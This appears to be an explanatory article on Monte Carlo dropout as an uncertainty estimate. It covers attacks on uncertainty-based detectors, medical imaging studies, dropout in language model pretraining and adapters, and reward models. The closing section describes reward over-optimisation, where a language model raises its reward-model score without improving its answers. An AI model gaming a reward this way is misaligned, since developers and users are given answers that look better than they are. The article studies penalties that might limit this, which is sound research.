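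During training, a single-step attack changes each image by up to ε per pixel in the direction that lowers mutual information. The ensemble then minimises

ordinary loss + 5 × (rise in mutual information/log K − ε/0.02)²

where K is the number of classes and ε is a random number between 0 and 0.02. The second term teaches the ensemble to become more uncertain the further an image is from the training data. With ten classes, log₂ K is 3.32 bits, so a change of 0.01 should raise mutual information by 1.66 bits.

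Everett and colleagues measured detection only at settings where the detector wrongly flags fewer than 1% of familiar images. They rescaled the AUC for this range so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. "Attacked" means a single-step attack altered the unfamiliar images to lower their mutual information.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Ordinary, attacked | Uncertainty training | Uncertainty training, attacked |
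|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and clothing | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| House numbers and CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Part of ImageNet and another photo set | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

With ordinary training, combining dropout with five separate networks gave almost no protection against even this weak attack. Uncertainty training helped a lot on small images but little on ImageNet. It lowered classification accuracy by 5% on CIFAR-10, 7% on the ImageNet subset, and less than 2% on the other datasets.

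The second row of the table is suspicious because the attack made the unfamiliar images *easier* to detect. The ensemble had been trained to respond to this kind of attack with higher uncertainty, so it may have learned to recognise the attack's traces. Everett and colleagues left iterative attacks for future work, which are the attacks that defeated dropout's uncertainty in tests by Feng and colleagues.

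## Where is dropout-based uncertainty useful today, and does it work for language models?

MC dropout can help decide which predictions a person should check when nobody is attacking the model. How well this works depends heavily on the task and on the method for turning the sampled predictions into an uncertainty score. MC dropout is harder to use with language models because developers generally pretrain large ones without dropout, so there are no trained subnetworks to sample.

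Gillis and Trappenberg describe MC dropout as a widely used baseline and a lightweight option where computing resources are limited. *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente, 2026) calls it a useful baseline for medical images.

### Outlining brain tumours

In *An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty–Error Correlation*, Saumya B (2025) tested whether the variance across masks shows where a network has outlined a tumour wrongly. The data were 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients, on which radiologists had outlined the tumours. The network was a U-Net, a standard design for labelling every pixel of an image, with a drop rate of 0.3 throughout. Saumya B trained it four times, once on unmodified scans and three times with random flips, rotations or changes of scale.

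For each test scan, Saumya B ran the model with 50 different dropout masks, computed the variance of the predictions at each pixel, and compared this variance map with a map of the wrongly labelled pixels. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the values in the two maps follow a straight line, while Spearman's compares only their rankings.

| Training scans | Overlap with true outline | Pearson, whole scan | Spearman, whole scan | Pearson, tumour boundary |
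|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.11 | −0.001 |
| Flipped | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.037 |
| Rotated | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.046 |
| Rescaled | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.020 |

The rank correlations for whole scans understate how well variance identifies errors, because errors are rare. Tumours cover about 1.7% of pixels. The first network found 78% of the tumour pixels, and 86% of the pixels it labelled as tumour were correct, so it got about 0.6% of all pixels wrong. If q is the share of wrong pixels, Spearman's correlation can't exceed about √(3q(1−q)), which is 0.13 here. A correlation of 0.11 means that a random wrong pixel has a higher variance than a random correct one roughly 92% of the time.

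However, most of the correct pixels are easy background. The variance barely helps identify which pixels are wrong along the predicted boundary, where errors concentrate. A doctor could use the variance to find the doubtful part of a scan but not to correct the outline.

Saumya B suggests that predictive entropy or mutual information might do better at the boundary, but neither is an obvious solution. Entropy tends to be high at the predicted boundary even if the outline is right, because the average probability crosses 0.5 there. Mutual information usually behaves much like the variance.

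### Grading eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina, and missing a serious case can cost a patient their sight. It therefore matters which grades of the disease a model is unsure about. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, split mutual information into one score per class:

C = (variance of the class's probability)/(2 × its average probability)

The formula comes from a series expansion of the entropy, and the scores add up to approximately the mutual information. Dividing by the average probability gives rare classes more weight. If a class gets probabilities of 0.02 and 0.10 from two masks, its score is 0.013. If it gets 0.46 and 0.54, the variance is the same but the score is 0.0016.

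Toure and Stephens used 39,970 photographs of retinas, 7,948 of them for testing. They graded the disease from 0 to 3, where grades 2 and 3 need treatment. They compared a version of the image network EfficientNet-B4 with variational inference throughout, a version with dropout at a rate of 0.3 before the final layer only, and an ensemble of five networks. The first two made 30 predictions per image.

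The expansion is accurate only if the sampled probabilities aren't too skewed. Toure and Stephens counted a score as reliable if the next term in the expansion was less than 30% of the score.

| True grade | Reliable: variational | Reliable: MC dropout | Reliable: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 88% | 96% |
| 1 | 97% | 72% | 91% |
| 2 | 82% | 54% | 92% |
| 3 | 63% | 22% | 85% |

A score that is reliable in this sense approximates the class's share of the mutual information well, but the uncertainty itself may still be wrong.

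To test that, they simulated referrals, in which the model passes its most uncertain images to a doctor and grades the rest. The table gives the share of serious cases it wrongly graded 0 or 1 among those it kept, averaged over all referral rates, so lower is better.

| Score used for referral | Variational | MC dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.604 | 0.249 | – |
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 0.425 | 0.354 |
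| Highest C of the two serious grades | 0.285 | 0.419 | 0.390 |
| Exchange between mild and serious grades | 0.416 | 0.197 | 0.223 |

The last score is high when probability shifts between a mild grade and a serious one from sample to sample. For each pair of a mild and a serious grade, it multiplies √(C of the mild grade × C of the serious grade) by the strength of their negative correlation, then adds up the results.

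MC dropout had the best result in the table, even though its per-class scores were the least reliable. This may be partly because its network was a better classifier. When the dropout and variational networks both used entropy to refer 20% of the images, the dropout network graded 87% of the remaining images correctly and the variational network 84%. At that referral rate, the ensemble missed the fewest serious cases, 24%, compared with 29% for dropout at its best.

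With dropout, predictive entropy also worked far better than mutual information, so much of the useful information was in the averaged prediction rather than in the total disagreement between masks. Applying dropout throughout the network might have done better. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2020 comparison by Brosse and co-workers in which last-layer dropout clearly improved on a plain network but gave only part of the benefit of full dropout.

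An ensemble's disagreement can also be less useful than dropout's. In *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025), the rank correlation between dropout's variance and the error was between 0.21 and 0.45 in every setting. For an ensemble of five networks, the correlation fell to about 0.04 when the test data differed mildly or moderately from the training data, apparently because the networks had converged to nearly the same solution. The ensemble did better under strong shift.

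### Pretraining without dropout

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection, a stage called pretraining. Hinton and colleagues used a drop rate of 0.5, but BERT, GPT-2 and T5, language models from around 2019, used only 0.1. The developers of newer open models such as LLaMA don't report using dropout. These newer models typically see each text only once, so they hardly overfit and have little need for dropout.

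Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether leaving out dropout is the right choice. They pretrained BERT, which fills in missing words, and Pythia, which predicts the next word, at 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Models trained without dropout predicted new text better. Without it, Pythia also did better on a grammar test, and BERT did better at answering questions. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training was worse than not using it at all. In the larger Pythia model, a drop rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3.

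A model with 1.4 billion parameters is small by current standards. The evidence about larger models comes from what their developers have published, and developers may have used dropout without reporting it.

Dropout could return if developers run short of text and train on the same data many times. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists tuned dropout among the proposed remedies for the resulting overfitting. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) includes dropout among the standard techniques but says that some of these often prove insufficient. Its own method hides parts of the input text instead of units in the network. Both papers cite the same 2023 study by Xue and co-workers, so they aren't independent evidence.

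### Masks in a network trained without them

If a language model was trained without dropout, neither the ensemble interpretation nor the Bayesian one justifies turning dropout on afterward and using the spread of its outputs over several runs to measure uncertainty.

The ensemble interpretation relies on dropout training to make the subnetworks usable. In a network trained without dropout, the weights have adapted to all the units being present. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of two inputs that are always equal in the training data, and the right answer at (1, 1) is 1. Weights of (0.5, 0.5) and (10, −9) both give that answer. At a drop rate of 0.5, with rescaling, the standard deviation across masks is 0.7 for the first pair and 13.5 for the second. Dropout training would push the weights strongly towards the first pair, but ordinary training would not, so the spread partly reflects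 which of the equally accurate weights training happened to produce.

The Bayesian interpretation also fails, for a related reason, if the model wasn't trained on the dropout loss. In that case, training never fitted the distribution of masked weights to the data, and the drop rate is arbitrary.

Dropout then measures only how sensitive the output is to noise. This sensitivity may still correlate with error, but one has to check this on labelled examples for each model and task.

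### Dropout on adapters

Fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model further on a specific task, can bring dropout back. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves each pretrained weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + BA

A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix W₀ has about 66,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. If the adapter is trained with dropout masks, the Bayesian interpretation can apply to it, but the spread of predictions across masks then leaves out uncertainty about the pretrained weights.

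Fine-tuning can make a model badly overconfident. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on a small set of two-choice common-sense questions. Accuracy rose from 51% to 76%, but the average negative log-probability of the right answer worsened from 1.66 to 2.61. Giving both answers equal probability would score 0.69.

Samplawski and colleagues compared MC dropout (drop rate 0.1, ten masks), ensembles of ten adapters and several other approximations on Qwen3 models. With little training data, the Bayesian methods gave better uncertainty than a single adapter. As the training set grew, all the methods gave increasingly similar results. On a set of science questions, temperature scaling was about as good as two leading Bayesian methods, so they recommend it to anyone who mainly wants good calibration.

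Dropout did relatively well when the model chose its own training examples, ten at a time. It roughly matched BLoB, which learns a mean and a variance for each weight in A and had done noticeably better than dropout in earlier calibration tests. Ensembles also did well, and ScalaBL, a method from the same group, did best.

Other comparisons are less favourable to dropout:

- On a set of mathematics problems, *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports 50.0% accuracy for MC dropout on a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, with a calibration error of 11.9 percentage points. The paper's own method, apparently on the same model, had 51.1% accuracy and a calibration error of 5.8 points.
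- In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), MC dropout was often less accurate than a single fine-tuned model, while separately trained ensembles were consistently more accurate.

Better approximations don't solve the problem of unfamiliar questions either. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) tested C-LoRA, a Bayesian adapter method, on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on the science questions, the model had a calibration error of 6.5 points on new questions from the same set, but 26 on chemistry questions and 30 on physics questions.

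Leaving the pretrained weights fixed may distort uncertainty estimates. Toure and Stephens trained image networks with a growing share of random labels, which should raise aleatoric uncertainty but not epistemic uncertainty. For each 1% rise in aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty changed by less than 0.05% in networks trained from scratch with variational inference, but by 0.7% to 2% in those with a fixed pretrained network and a Bayesian final part. Adapters also modify earlier layers, so the distortion may be smaller with them.

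Dropout's main advantage is that it requires little training, but this also matters less when the alternative is an ensemble of adapters. The members of an adapter ensemble share the same pretrained model, and a typical training run in the tests by Samplawski and colleagues took 5 to 20 minutes. Peak memory at prediction time was nearly the same for masks and adapters, because the program ran the samples one after another.

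### Uncertainty in reward models

Developers also train language models to give answers that people prefer. They first train a *reward model*, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to give each answer a score r. The predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training then teaches the language model to produce answers with high scores. Some of those scores are too high, so training can raise scores without improving the answers. This is called over-optimisation.

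A possible remedy is to subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from each score. If answer A scores 8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and answer B scores 9 with a standard deviation of 3, subtracting one standard deviation leaves 7.5 for A and 6 for B. This works only if the uncertainty is high where the score is wrong.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways to estimate this uncertainty. The dropout version fine-tunes a language model with dropout masks just before its final layer. It scores an answer by how much more probable the answer is under the fine-tuned model than under the original, and it uses the spread of scores across masks as the uncertainty. The other three methods were an ensemble of adapters, an ensemble of small networks on a fixed language model, and a Bayesian linear layer on a fixed language model. The main training set had about 62,000 pairs of answers.

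The comparison gave methods higher scores for confidence in correct choices and lower scores for confidence in wrong ones. No method scored best in every setting. Dropout and adapter ensembles did better than the other two methods when all four started from a general language model. The methods that kept the language model fixed improved a lot when that model had already been trained on human preferences, and the Bayesian linear layer scored highest in most settings. All four methods had a calibration error below 0.1 for the two model sizes examined.

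*RewardUQ* didn't train language models on these scores, so it doesn't show whether any of the methods limits over-optimisation. It cites two 2024 studies that addressed this question for separately trained ensembles. Coste and co-workers concluded that ensembles help, and Eisenstein and co-workers that they reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. The two dropout studies it cites used the uncertainty to choose or weight training data, so they didn't test whether a dropout penalty would limit over-optimisation.

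Dropout may help less here. Training on a penalised score searches for answers that score highly under every mask, much like attacks that target both a label and its uncertainty. If masks are applied only before the final layer, every sampled score also depends on the same internal representation of the answer, so an error there can raise all the scores. Separately trained reward models can differ in more than their final layer, but they often start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same human choices, so they can still share errors.
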